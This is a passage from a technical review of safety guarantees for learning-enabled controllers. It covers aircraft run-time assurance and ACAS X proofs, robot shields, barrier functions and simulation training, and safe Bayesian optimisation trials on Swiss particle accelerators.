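The standards body ASTM has standardized this architecture as F3269. The first edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), gave drone developers guidance on what evidence to offer an aviation authority. The second, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), is still mainly for drones but allows some uses on crewed aircraft. Its appendices work through examples of a ground collision avoidance system, a machine-learning autopilot and an adaptive flight controller based on a neural network.

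The standard allows run-time assurance as an alternative to "design-time assurance", in which a developer documents how software was specified, written and tested. Such documentation is hard to produce for a neural network or for a purchased component whose source code is unavailable. Under F3269, the developer can leave such a component unassured and surround it with an input manager, a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. These parts must meet the level of assurance set in a safety assessment. The developer can also update the unassured component after certification with less reapproval work.

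Developers derive requirements from F3269 and verify them by "acceptable engineering practices", which need not include a formal proof. Collins Aerospace's 2020 presentation *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* describes an architecture meant to keep any remaining surprises in a learned component from affecting safety. It recommends formally verifying that architecture, but only "ideally". Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, some of them from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Boeing and the German Aerospace Center, explain the standard's reasoning in a paper. Their involvement shows that regulators and manufacturers take the standard seriously. But compliance does not by itself certify an aircraft, and the rules for certifying learned components are a separate matter.

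Monitors that are verified separately may still be unsafe together. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to both hit the ground and cross a forbidden boundary. A system that handles the most urgent danger first would climb away from the ground and might cross the boundary as it did so, even if each recovery function were correct on its own. Engineers have to analyse the two functions together to rule out this conflict, which removes some of the simplicity that made the architecture attractive.

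### ACAS X: proving advice safe

ACAS X is an FAA system that tells pilots to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed when another aircraft comes too close. It succeeds TCAS, which dates from the 1970s. Its designers computed its advice from a Markov decision process, the same kind of model that underlies reinforcement learning. They wrote down the probabilities themselves and solved the problem before any aircraft flew with the result, rather than having the system learn by trial and error.

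*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) describes how ACAS X chooses its advisories. The designers divide possible encounters into a grid and assign a large negative score to a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They give each advisory a small negative score to discourage unnecessary ones. They then use dynamic programming to compute the expected total score of each action at each grid point. In flight, ACAS X interpolates between grid points and, with some extra rules, chooses the action with the highest score.

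A table of this kind makes the best trade-off on average but provides no absolute guarantee. For example, if a collision scored −1 and an advisory −0.01, the table would issue no advisory whenever one would reduce the chance of a collision by less than one percentage point.

The obvious way to verify the table is to check every entry, but it has more than 29 million interpolation regions, which give rise to at least half a trillion cases. Jeannin and colleagues, whose work Cleaveland and colleagues extend, instead proved which advisories are safe in which situations. They used hybrid-systems verification, which combines discrete decisions, such as a change of advisory, with the continuous motion of the aircraft. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) gives their first theorem in essentially this form:

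(init ∧ L) → [((advisory; ?L ∪ skip); acc; motion)\*] nocol

L is the condition that the current advisory would remain safe if the pilot followed it forever, and init contains simple facts about the constants. Inside the brackets, the system either issues a new advisory that passes the test ?L or keeps the old one ("skip"). The pilot then chooses an acceleration, and both aircraft move. The star means that these steps can repeat any number of times, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". If L holds at the start, no collision ever occurs.

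To illustrate L, suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same height and closing head-on at 800 feet per second. ACAS X advises one of them to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. The FAA assumes that the pilot accelerates upwards at a quarter of g or more, about 8 feet per second squared. At that acceleration, the aircraft reaches the required rate in 3.1 seconds and gains 39 feet. It must gain 100 feet before the horizontal distance falls to 500 feet, and the remaining 61 feet take another 2.4 seconds. The advisory is therefore safe only if the aircraft start at least about 4,900 feet apart. If the pilot takes five seconds to react, the delay in the ACAS X specification, the distance rises to about 8,900 feet.

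The proof covers every response that complies with the advisory, including steeper climbs. But it assumes the other aircraft flies in a straight line at constant speed. If the other pilot also starts to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, the vertical gap in the example never opens. Pilots do manoeuvre in these situations. In 2002 two airliners collided over Überlingen even though both had received TCAS instructions.

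Cleaveland and colleagues therefore treat the encounter as a game in which the other aircraft can change course and climb rate within set bounds. They prove that, under stated conditions, the pilot always has some manoeuvre that prevents a collision. This model of the other aircraft is much more realistic, but the proof has to exclude intruders that can outmanoeuvre the pilot's own aircraft, since no strategy would be sure to work against them. The proof also does not guarantee that the pilot will choose a safe manoeuvre.

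An engineer can find unsafe advice by comparing the table with the proved regions and looking for advisories that fail L. An advisory that fails in the simplest model does not always lead to a collision, because a later, stronger advisory may still separate the aircraft. Jeannin and colleagues therefore also developed a weaker condition, "safeable", under which the pilot follows one advisory for a limited time and then another.

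The theorem applies to advisories from any source, so it can also help with a neural network that replaces the table. One option is to prove in advance that the network's advisories satisfy L for every possible input. The other is run-time assurance, which checks each advisory in flight and falls back on something simpler if the advisory fails. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites a flight test by Cofer, Sattigeri and colleagues of a collision-avoidance neural network with run-time assurance. A flight test can show that the network and its monitor work together, but not that the network's advisories are safe for every input.

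It is unclear whether the proofs led the FAA to change the fielded ACAS X logic. Without a documented change, the rating for the fielded table is "no visible influence." The theorem identifies advice that is safe under its assumptions but does not prove that the table always gives such advice.

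## Robots: filtering actions and training in simulation

Developers have two main ways to keep a learning robot from doing damage. They can check each action before the motors carry it out, or they can train the policy in a simulator, where mistakes are harmless, and install it only once it works. The strongest theorems are about checking actions, but commercial developers rely mainly on simulation and then add torque limits, emergency stops and rules about distance from people.

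### Shields

A shield is a safety filter that software builds in advance from a finite-state model of the robot and its surroundings and a rule in temporal logic. Temporal logic is a notation for statements about what happens over time, such as "a collision never occurs" or "the drone reaches its target within 30 minutes". The software handles a deadline by adding a clock to each state, so a map of 10,000 positions with a deadline 30 steps away becomes a model of about 300,000 states. Breaking the rule then means reaching a state marked "unsafe".

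The software works backwards from the unsafe states:

1. Mark every unsafe state as dangerous.
2. Mark any state in which every available action could lead to a dangerous state, given the worst response from wind or other traffic.
3. Repeat step 2 until it marks nothing new.

In each remaining state, the robot has at least one action that keeps it out of danger whatever the surroundings do. The shield permits only such actions. It can give the learner a list of them to choose from, or replace a forbidden action after the learner chooses it. The guarantee is absolute if the model covers everything the real surroundings can do.

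In strong enough wind, every state may be dangerous, and then no absolute shield exists. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* also describes a probabilistic shield, which permits an action if the robot could still keep its risk below a threshold by being as cautious as possible afterwards. But the shield applies this test afresh at every step and doesn't force the robot to be cautious later. Suppose the threshold is 10 per cent over four steps, and a shortcut carries a 6 per cent risk each time. The shield always permits the shortcut, because a single use stays below 10 per cent, but a policy that takes it at all four steps fails about 22 per cent of the time.

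A shield that tolerates a small risk can work better than one that tolerates none. In one of the article's simulations, a drone delivers packages between buildings, and wind has a 5 per cent chance of displacing it at each step. With shields that tolerated a risk of 3 or 5 per cent over 20 steps, the drone learned faster and earned more reward than with a zero-risk shield, which sent it on a long detour. It also did better than with no shield.

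Current methods can handle models with billions of states, but a robot can need far more. Dividing the position and speed of each of six joints into 100 steps gives 100¹², or 10²⁴, states. Researchers have adapted shields to continuous motion, but the article describes their use in robotics and driving as "first steps".

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function avoids listing states. The designer writes down a safety margin h, which is positive inside the limit, zero on it and negative beyond it. The filter then requires every command to satisfy

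dh/dt ≥ −α h

where α is a positive constant. The margin may shrink, but only at a rate proportional to what is left of it. Even if it shrinks as fast as the rule allows, it follows the curve h(0)e^(−αt), which approaches zero but never reaches it.

For a robot driving straight at a wall, the margin h can be the distance left before it reaches a required clearance. At approach speed v, the margin changes at the rate −v, so the condition becomes v ≤ αh. With α = 2 per second, the robot may approach at no more than 1 metre per second when the margin is 0.5 metres, and no more than 0.5 metres per second when it is 0.25 metres. At the 0.5-metre margin, the filter would reduce a learned policy's command of 1.5 metres per second to 1 and leave a command of 0.8 unchanged.

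A robot with several motors can satisfy the condition in many ways, so the filter solves a small optimisation problem at every step:

minimise over u: ‖u − u_des‖²  subject to  dh/dt ≥ −α h  and the motors' limits

Here u_des is the policy's command and u is the command the motors receive. The filter therefore makes the smallest correction that satisfies the condition, whereas the aircraft systems in the previous section hand full control to a backup controller. According to *Safety-Critical Control for Robots*, a textbook chapter, barrier functions are popular largely because this condition is easy to add to existing control designs.

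The hard part is choosing h. Suppose the robot in the example can brake at only 1 metre per second every second. At 2 metres per second with 1 metre of margin, it satisfies v ≤ αh, but it needs 2 metres to stop, so the filter has allowed a state in which no command can stop it in time. A better margin subtracts the stopping distance, h = d − v²/2a, where d is the distance left and a is the braking rate. This margin is −1 metre in the same state, so a filter based on it would have intervened earlier.

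The filter also needs accurate measurements, frequent updates, and a model that predicts how each command changes h. A sensor that overestimates distance by 10 centimetres can let the robot go 10 centimetres past the limit. If the filter in the original example updated only once a second, the robot could travel a metre between updates at the permitted 1 metre per second, although it had only half a metre of margin.

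### Finding a safe set for a complex robot

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a general way to find a valid margin. For each point on a grid of states, it computes the smallest margin the robot would have if it used the best control against the worst disturbance. Every state where this number is positive is safe. The method finds the largest safe set, up to the accuracy of the grid, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of variables. At 100 grid points per variable, three variables need a million points and ten need 10²⁰.

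Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the grid with their method, PS2-RL. It starts with a small region around a steady condition, within which a simple controller provably keeps the robot. Reinforcement learning then trains a backup policy to reach that region from as many states as possible without breaking a limit. Before each action, the filter simulates the backup policy to ensure that a recovery remains available, as in run-time assurance for aircraft, so the backup policy needs no proof of its own. A second policy then learns the task with the filter attached.

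The team tested PS2-RL in simulation on two tasks whose target paths were designed to leave the safe area. In one, a unicycle, a simple vehicle model with three state variables, had to stay within 1.8 metres of a lane's centre while following a path that swung out to 2.5 metres. In the other, a quadrotor with ten state variables had to stay below a 3-metre ceiling while following a loop that reached 3.5 metres. PS2-RL broke no limit in 10,000 test episodes of either task. Constrained policy optimisation, which limits constraint violations only on average, stayed safe in 64 per cent of the unicycle episodes and 70 per cent of the quadrotor episodes.

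These perfect scores mainly show that the code works, because the filter and the simulator used the same equations of motion. An ordinary learner with a heavy penalty for violations also scored 100 per cent on the unicycle and 99.9 per cent on the quadrotor, though it followed the paths less closely. The theorem, however, covers every starting state from which the backup policy can recover, including those that no test sampled.

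For that, it needs either an exact deterministic model or a differentiable simulator, one that can calculate how a small change in a command affects the result. Yun and colleagues leave uncertain dynamics, limits that depend on perception, and hardware tests to future work. PS2-RL is good evidence that provable filters can work with more variables than a grid allows, but it doesn't show that they work on a real robot.

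PS2-RL also has a practical drawback, because the trained policy can depend on the filter for safety. When the team removed the filter from the trained quadrotor policy, the share of safe episodes fell from 100 per cent to zero. The policy had learned to follow the path as closely as the filter allowed, but not to avoid the limit by itself. An engineer who installed such a policy would have to treat the filter as a critical part, and a filter fault could be more dangerous than it would be with a policy that avoids the limit without help.

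### Training in simulation

Most developers of walking robots avoid the problem of safe exploration by training in a physics simulator, where a fall does no damage. Simulation also gives the robot far more practice than it could get in the real world. If a computer runs 4,000 copies of a robot at normal speed, each hour provides nearly six months of experience.

No simulator matches the real machine exactly, and a policy can learn to depend on an inaccurate detail of the simulation, such as the friction of the floor. Developers therefore vary the physics at random between episodes, which is called domain randomisation. A policy that works on thousands of slightly different simulated robots has a good chance of working on the real one.

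Mestres and colleagues used this method on the Unitree G1, a commercially available humanoid. The simulated robot chose an action 50 times a second in ten-second episodes. The simulator varied the ground friction, pushed the robot's body, and added errors to its joint readings and centre-of-mass estimate. For the drone, they varied thrust, drag and delays. They then ran the policies on the real machines without further training.

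Their theorem limits violations during training, but this training took place in simulation, where violations did no damage. The team acknowledges that some of the theorem's assumptions were not met. The proof also does not directly cover changing limits, and in the crawling task they lowered the permitted body height from 0.3 to 0.2 metres during training.

They also found that ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty for violations was about as safe on the squatting task, once they had found the right penalty. That penalty depended heavily on the task, and they could not know it in advance. Finding it by trial and error on hardware could mean breaking several robots. In a simulator it takes only computing time, which helps explain why commercial developers have had little need for algorithms with safety proofs.

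A robot trained in simulation still needs protection once it is built. Randomisation covers only the variations its developers include, so a policy trained on simulated floors ranging from rough concrete to polished tile has had no training on ice. Even within the chosen range, the policy trains on samples, whereas a theorem that gives an absolute guarantee covers every value. People, cloth and cluttered rooms are also much harder to simulate than a rigid leg on a hard floor, and developers often train manipulation policies on recorded human demonstrations as well.

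A low failure rate in simulation can still be too high for routine use. Suppose a walking policy falls once in 10,000 simulated episodes of ten seconds each. Even if the simulator were perfect, the robot would fall about once every 28 hours of walking. And if a joint wears out or the robot gets a new tool, the policy needs more training, either in the simulator or on the machine itself, and training on the machine brings back the original problem.

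### Learning on the machine

A few research teams do let robots explore on hardware. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that risk and data requirements largely restrict reinforcement learning to tasks with accurate simulators or good demonstrations. Their algorithm starts with a rough model of the robot and generates many versions of its dynamics that fit what the team knows. It tries a policy on the robot only if the predicted cost stays below the limit by a margin in every version. Each trial rules out some of the possible dynamics, so the algorithm can gradually permit bolder policies.

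By the theorem, there is a high probability that every policy the algorithm tries has an expected cost within the limit. In the terms of the first section, this is an average promise that also holds during learning. The theorem requires at least one of the generated versions to be close to the truth, and the number of versions needed grows exponentially with the number of state variables. If a version had an independent 14 per cent chance of being close enough in each of six variables, the team would need about 610,000 versions to be 99 per cent sure that at least one was close enough in all six.

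Vignola and colleagues find that far fewer are enough in practice. They ran the algorithm on a remote-controlled race car that had to drive around a pile of tyres, and the car improved while its collision penalty stayed within the limit in three training runs. The theorem covers models built with Gaussian processes, a statistical method that gives an uncertainty range with each prediction, but the car used an ensemble of neural networks. The team also started from recordings of the real car, because no algorithm can certify a first trial as safe without prior knowledge. This experiment is a laboratory demonstration at the level "method used without its guarantee".

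Safe exploration is rated "no visible influence" for commercial walking and manipulation robots. There is no documented case of a manufacturer relying on a safe-exploration theorem to train a walking or manipulation policy on hardware. This rating does not cover safe methods for tuning a few settings of an existing controller, which researchers have tried on quadrotors.

### Torque limits, stops and standards

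Once a learned policy runs on a robot, simpler components limit what it can do. The G1 policies, for example, output target joint angles rather than forces. A conventional controller turns each target into a torque, using a formula such as

τ = K(q_target − q) − D q̇

where q is the joint angle, q̇ its rate of change, and K and D are fixed gains. The motor drive can then cap the result. If K is 100 newton-metres per radian and a stationary joint is 0.5 radians from its target, the formula gives 50 newton-metres, but a drive with a limit of 30 delivers only 30. The cap works whatever the policy commands. However, a robot can stay within every torque limit and still fall on someone.

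Industrial safety standards such as ISO 10218 set rules for keeping people away from moving robots. One common approach requires the robot to stop before a person could reach it. Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres per second, and the robot moves at 1 metre per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and needs another 0.4 seconds to stop. The person covers 0.8 metres in those 0.5 seconds. The robot covers 0.1 metres before it brakes and 0.2 metres while braking. The system must therefore begin the stop while the person and robot are at least 1.1 metres apart, plus an allowance for measurement error.

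This rule resembles a barrier function because it ties the permitted speed to the remaining distance, but it did not come from barrier-function research. Safety engineers used the same calculation for light curtains around machines before researchers developed the modern barrier-function filter. A related standard, ISO 13849, grades the circuits that trigger the stop by how rarely they fail dangerously. Level d, common for industrial robots, allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. That figure measures the reliability of the stop function and does not depend on how the policy was trained.

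Emergency stops are harder to design for humanoids than for industrial arms. An arm can brake and hold its position, but a standing humanoid that loses power falls over, so it needs a fallback controller that brings it to a stable posture before it shuts down. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a new Agility Robotics model that drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner, presumably because a kneeling robot is much less likely to topple. In 2025, ISO was working on a standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that must balance actively.

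Other recent standards mostly set performance tests. ISO's industrial rules were written for machines with a fixed base or wheels, so legged robots needed separate tests. The first international standard for legged robots, published in September 2026, covers stairs, slopes and obstacles, according to *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* (Jin, 2026). China led the work, according to *中国牵头制定！全球首个腿式机器人国际标准发布* (吴, 2026).

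China's first six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027. According to the Beijing Daily article *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), they recommend a top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people. They also require a robot to update its sensor readings of its own body at least 200 times a second and to grasp rigid objects successfully at least 90 per cent of the time. One of the six specifies a simulation platform for running the same tests on different companies' robots. A simple filter can enforce a speed limit, and common tests make robots easier to compare, but none of the requirements the article describes calls for a proof about a learned policy.

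*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that key safety standards have adapted more slowly than the technology has advanced. Most of the studies dealt with physical safety, and fewer with standards. The HRI4Humanoids working group is still collecting expert advice for standards on how humanoids should behave around people, including how close they should come and how they should use touch.

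### A barrier-function filter on the market

At least one company, 3Laws Robotics, sells a filter based on barrier functions. The company grew out of research at Caltech, and its main product, Supervisor, is software for warehouse robots, drones, robot arms and ground vehicles (SiliconANGLE, 2024). Aaron Ames, who helped develop the modern barrier-function filter, co-founded the company (The Robot Report, *3Laws on robot safety and the evolution of bipedal locomotion*, 2024). He is also a co-author of the humanoid and drone study by Mestres and colleagues.

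3Laws Robotics sells the filter partly as a way to get more work out of robots. Its *3Laws Product Overview* (2023) promises fewer emergency stops and less excessive caution. Singletary, the company's chief executive, argues in *The Case for a Safety-First Foundation in Embodied AI* that developers can test new algorithms faster if a barrier function prevents collisions. This is a vendor's view, but the argument is plausible. A conventional laser scanner stops or slows the robot when something enters a fixed zone, while a barrier-function filter can steer around the obstacle and keep going.

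A tutorial in the documentation of Nav2, an open-source navigation package for mobile robots, shows how Supervisor works in practice. Nav2's team wrote the tutorial, and 3Laws sponsored it. Supervisor receives the navigation software's speed commands, adjusts them at a suggested rate of 50 times a second and passes them on. The tutorial says that Supervisor can prevent collisions on its own, but recommends using it alongside safety-rated equipment, not as a strict replacement. It also recommends navigation software that can plan a way around obstacles. Otherwise, the path-following software may keep steering the robot towards an obstacle while Supervisor steers it away, and the robot stops.

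Some of the suggested settings weaken any formal guarantee. Users who have not measured the errors in their robot's position estimates can keep the default values, and those unsure which motion model to choose can select the "direct" one. With a cheap laser scanner, the tutorial suggests accepting scans with the wrong number of readings and treating a missing reading as infinite distance. This is often reasonable because a pulse that hits nothing does not return, but a pulse that hits glass or a very dark surface may not return either, and the filter would then calculate a large safety margin where there is an obstacle.

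An event listing, *Robotics Conferences and Presentations*, advertises Supervisor as having "provable safety" and supporting compliance with ISO 13849 and ISO 10218. Supporting compliance is weaker than certification, and the barrier-function theorem applies to a particular robot only if someone has checked its model, sensors and braking. Supervisor therefore falls under "method used without its guarantee". A customer could do those checks and reach the higher level, but no public record documents such a case.

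Filters based on reachability have made less commercial progress. Llanes and Coogan's open-source software, described in *A ROS Package for UAV Run Time Assurance with In-the-Loop Reachability*, combines reachability with barrier functions to keep drones from hitting obstacles, but it is a research tool. The ordinary stop zones and emergency stops on most commercial robots rate "no visible influence" because they come from an older tradition of machine safety.

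## Tuning machines with safe Bayesian optimisation

Many machines already have a good controller and need only the right values for a few settings, such as the gains of a drone's position controller or the currents in an accelerator's magnets. Engineers usually find these values by trial and error, which takes time and wears out hardware. Bayesian optimisation automates the search. It fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next trial, so it needs relatively few trials. Google's optimisation service Vizier, which uses the method, has tuned parameters for more than 70 million problems, according to *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026).

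Ordinary Bayesian optimisation may try any setting in the permitted range, including one that makes the drone unstable. Safe Bayesian optimisation is a form of safe exploration that learns a few numbers instead of a whole policy, so it ought to be a favourable case for a formal guarantee.

### How SafeOpt works

The best-known method is SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos, Burdick and Krause published in 2015. Let f(x) be the machine's performance at setting x, and let any performance below a threshold h count as unsafe. SafeOpt then works as follows:

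1. Start from at least one setting that engineers already know to be safe.
2. Run the machine and fit a Gaussian process to all the results so far. For every setting, tried or untried, this gives a predicted mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which is small near tried settings and grows further away.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound for each setting, μ − βσ, where β sets the degree of caution.
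4. Put a setting in the safe set if its lower bound is at least h.
5. Within the safe set, find the settings that might be the best and those that might extend the set. Try whichever of these has the most uncertain prediction, then return to step 2.

Suppose a setting has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the threshold is 0.5. With β = 2, the lower bound is 0.6, so SafeOpt may try the setting. With β = 4, the lower bound is 0.4, so SafeOpt does not try the setting until nearby trials have reduced the uncertainty.

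Step 4 describes a variant that is popular in robotics. The original algorithm also uses a Lipschitz constant L, the most that performance can change per unit change in the setting. It admits a new setting only if a setting already in the safe set has a lower bound on performance that would still meet the safety threshold after the largest possible drop between the two. If that bound is 0.6, the threshold is 0.5 and L is 0.5, only settings within 0.2 units qualify.

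The theorem depends on β being large enough. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, discuss a modern version that amounts to

β = B + (R/√λ) · √( ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ) )

R describes the size of the measurement noise, λ is the noise variance used in the model, and the matrix K contains the model's similarity value for each pair of tried settings. B is an upper bound on the norm of f, which measures how large and jagged f is by the model's standards. With this β, the probability is at least 1 − δ that f lies within β standard deviations of the mean at every setting and after every trial. If the other assumptions also hold, the whole run is free of unsafe trials with at least the same probability.

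This is a strong guarantee because it covers learning from the first trial. But β is always larger than B, so if B is 10, SafeOpt can admit the setting in the example only once its standard deviation is below 0.03.

### Trials on two Swiss accelerators

The most thorough tests on large machines took place on two accelerators at the Paul Scherrer Institute (PSI) in Switzerland, SwissFEL and HIPA. SwissFEL accelerates electrons to produce very short X-ray pulses, and operators tune it to make the pulses as energetic as possible. HIPA produces a 1.3-megawatt proton beam. Protons that stray from the beam damage the machine and make it radioactive, so operators tune HIPA to reduce these losses.

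Paul Scherrer Institut's *News from SwissFEL* (2018), an early set of slides, reports tests with up to 12 settings at once. The software could return the machine to a good configuration after someone had deliberately detuned it, and a person who tried to tune four settings by hand faster than the software failed. The team already wanted to turn the software into a control-room tool. *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (2019) reports that SwissFEL's operators were using a competing method, a simple optimiser that made random changes and often worked well if it ran for long enough. In that paper's tests, the safe method kept to its constraint.

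The main results come from *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization* (2022), by Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues, including Krause, one of SafeOpt's inventors. The original SafeOpt compares settings on a grid, but grids are as impractical for 16 magnets as they are for reachability calculations with many variables. The team instead used LineBO, a variant that searches along one line at a time. One version changes a single magnet at a time. Another, the "ascent" version, first samples a small region around the best known setting and then searches in the most promising direction. The team could also limit each step to 10 per cent of the permitted range, because the accelerator's feedback systems need time to settle after a large change.

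On HIPA, the software tried to reduce a weighted sum of about 60 loss signals. It also had to keep 224 signals, mostly currents, temperatures and beam losses, below their limits. Where a signal had a warning level below the level that stops the beam, the team used the warning level as the limit. They compared safe LineBO with an unconstrained version and with two standard optimisers, Nelder-Mead and CMA-ES, which have no safety constraints.

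| Method | Low intensity, 5 magnets | Full intensity, 16 magnets |
|---|---|---|
| Nelder-Mead | Exceeded limits at steps 2 to 4, stopped the beam at step 12 | No run reported |
| LineBO without constraints | Stopped the beam at step 19 | No run reported |
| CMA-ES | Exceeded a limit at step 12 without stopping the beam | Stopped the beam; run ended after 50 steps |
| Safe LineBO, one magnet at a time | No violation recorded | Stopped the beam; run ended after 110 steps |
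| Safe LineBO, ascent version | No violation recorded | Two full runs without stopping the beam |

At low intensity, all the safe versions reduced losses to about the same level as CMA-ES. At full intensity, the ascent version matched or beat both CMA-ES and human operators. Low-intensity tuning took about one and a half times as long without the ascent version's limit on step size.

These results suggest that modelling the constraints helps, but there were too few runs to estimate how often a safe version would stop the beam. Even if it stopped the beam in 30 per cent of runs, there would be a 49 per cent chance of two runs in a row without a stop.

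The paper's headline figure is 16 parameters and 224 constraints, but in the 16-magnet runs the team merged all 224 signals into one constraint, the highest signal relative to its limit, and used no safety margin. The highest of many smooth curves has a kink wherever one curve overtakes another, and a Gaussian process designed for smooth functions predicts kinks badly. Kirschner and colleagues suspect that these poor predictions, or noise in a signal close to its limit, caused the safe method to stop the beam. They recommend more cautious settings, such as the 10 per cent margin they used at low intensity.

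The SwissFEL experiment in the same paper is weaker evidence about safety. The team combined 16 loss monitors into one constraint and saw no losses while tuning, so the constraint had little to prevent. The experiment did show that small steps kept the X-ray output steadier, which matters if operators want to tune the machine while scientists are using it.

### Judging the safe set by eye

The PSI team set β to 1 instead of calculating it from the theorem. For a loss signal, where high values are dangerous, the predicted mean plus one standard deviation must then stay below the limit. Even if the model were exactly right, a setting that only just passed this test would have about a 16 per cent chance of exceeding the limit. The 10 per cent margin reduces that risk, but the full-intensity runs had no margin.

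The team relied heavily on expert judgement instead. After measuring the first safe setting, an operator can plot the model's predicted safe set for each parameter. If the set looks too large, the operator can narrow the permitted range or shorten the model's length scale. A shorter length scale makes the model more cautious because each measurement then has less influence on predictions for distant settings. In an artificial example, length scales of 0.1 and 0.2 led to cautious expansion, while 0.5 made the model misjudge an unsafe setting as safe, and the algorithm tried it. The team used 0.2 on the accelerators and watched live plots for signs that the model was too smooth.

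Relying on operators to judge whether a plot is reasonable is a sensible way to use experience that nobody has expressed mathematically. But their judgement does not establish a bound on the function's norm, and Kirschner and colleagues warn that no method can guarantee safety if the machine behaves in a way its model does not account for.

HIPA also has a separate protection system that stops the beam when a signal crosses its hard limit. It acts before the tuning software records the measurement, so nobody knows how large those violations were. The hardware's safety therefore did not depend on the learning algorithm. The algorithm's job was to avoid interruptions, since restarting the accelerator takes time.

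It is unclear whether operators now use the tool routinely. In the January 2022 talk *Automation of accelerator tuning with safety constraints using Bayesian Optimisation*, Snuverink (2022) called it "ready to use" and said it had been used at SwissFEL, HIPA and a muon beamline named PiE1. But Snuverink also said that the tool was tricky to install and still needed an operator, and planned further experiments for that spring. PiE1 was a good candidate for everyday use because staff had to retune the beam by hand about every hour, but the December 2021 test there adjusted 20 settings without any safety constraints.

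The Swiss Data Science Center's project page, *PACMAN HIPA*, states that the team "deployed" the tuning tool and lists the project as completed. It does not mention routine use, and it credits the gains in stability to the project's separate model for forecasting beam interruptions. The public record is therefore evidence of field trials on both accelerators, which belong at the level "method used without its guarantee".

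### The bound that engineers cannot supply

PSI's choice of β was typical. As far as Fiedler, Menn and colleagues knew, every earlier implementation of SafeOpt or its variants had replaced the β from the safety proof with a heuristic, usually a constant such as 2, 3 or 4, which voids the guarantee. One reason was that the older formulas for β were so cautious, or so hard to compute, that the algorithm could barely explore.

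Fiedler and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice. They generated 100 artificial functions with a norm of 10 and ran each algorithm 10,000 times on every function. Each run had 20 trials and fresh noise. The last column below gives the performance of the final setting, on a scale where 0 is the safety threshold and 100 is the best possible result.

| Version | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never got started | Final performance |
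|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75 |
| Proved β, norm bound too low (2.5) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76 |
| Proved β, correct norm (10) | 0 | 0 | 30.40% | 82.45 |
| Proved β, norm bound too high (20) | 0 | 0 | 68.34% | 76.69 |
| LoSBO, their replacement | 0 | 0 | 0.02% | 90.90 |

With β = 2, SafeOpt made at least one unsafe trial in 2,862 of the 10,000 runs on the worst function. The average rate across functions was much lower, and Fiedler and colleagues accept that heuristic values of β have worked well in real experiments. But an engineer with a new machine cannot know whether it resembles the average function or the worst one, and cannot adjust β after a few failures, because the method is meant to prevent them altogether.

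The proved β was completely safe when the algorithm had the right norm, although nearly a third of runs never started. In practice, engineers don't know the right norm, and when Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of it, they found none that turns ordinary engineering knowledge, such as the physics of a motor, into a number for the bound B. Guessing high also works poorly, because a bound of 20 instead of 10 stopped more than two thirds of runs from starting.

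*Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) explains that a finite set of data generally gives only an underestimate of the RKHS norm. The smoothest curve through the measurements has the smallest norm, but the true function might have a sharp dip between two of them. An underestimate is worse for safety than an overestimate. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2024), the shorter paper for control engineers, concludes that nobody can currently ensure the practical safety of SafeOpt-type algorithms while they depend on a bound on this norm.

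### Replacing the norm with a slope

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues propose to drop the norm and rely on the Lipschitz constant L. Their algorithm, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimisation (LoSBO), also needs a number E that the measurement noise never exceeds. After a trial at setting xₜ gives the result yₜ, LoSBO adds a new setting x to the safe set if

yₜ − E − L · d(xₜ, x) ≥ h

where d is the distance between the two settings. The proof takes one line. The true performance at xₜ is at least yₜ − E, and it can fall by at most L · d on the way to x, so the performance at x is at least h.

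For example, let the measured result be 0.8, the noise limit 0.05, the threshold 0.5 and L = 0.5. The true result is then at least 0.25 above the threshold, so every setting within 0.5 units of the measured one is safe. This guarantee is absolute, whereas SafeOpt's is probabilistic. The algorithm still uses the Gaussian process to choose which safe setting to try, but a bad model can now only slow the search, so engineers can adjust β freely. However, SafeOpt's proof that it will eventually find the best reachable setting no longer applies.

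LoSBO's excellent results in the table depend partly on information an engineer would not have. The experimenters knew each artificial function, so they could calculate its steepest slope and set L 10 per cent higher. For a real machine, they suggest deriving L from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, object that L is about as hard to estimate as the norm.

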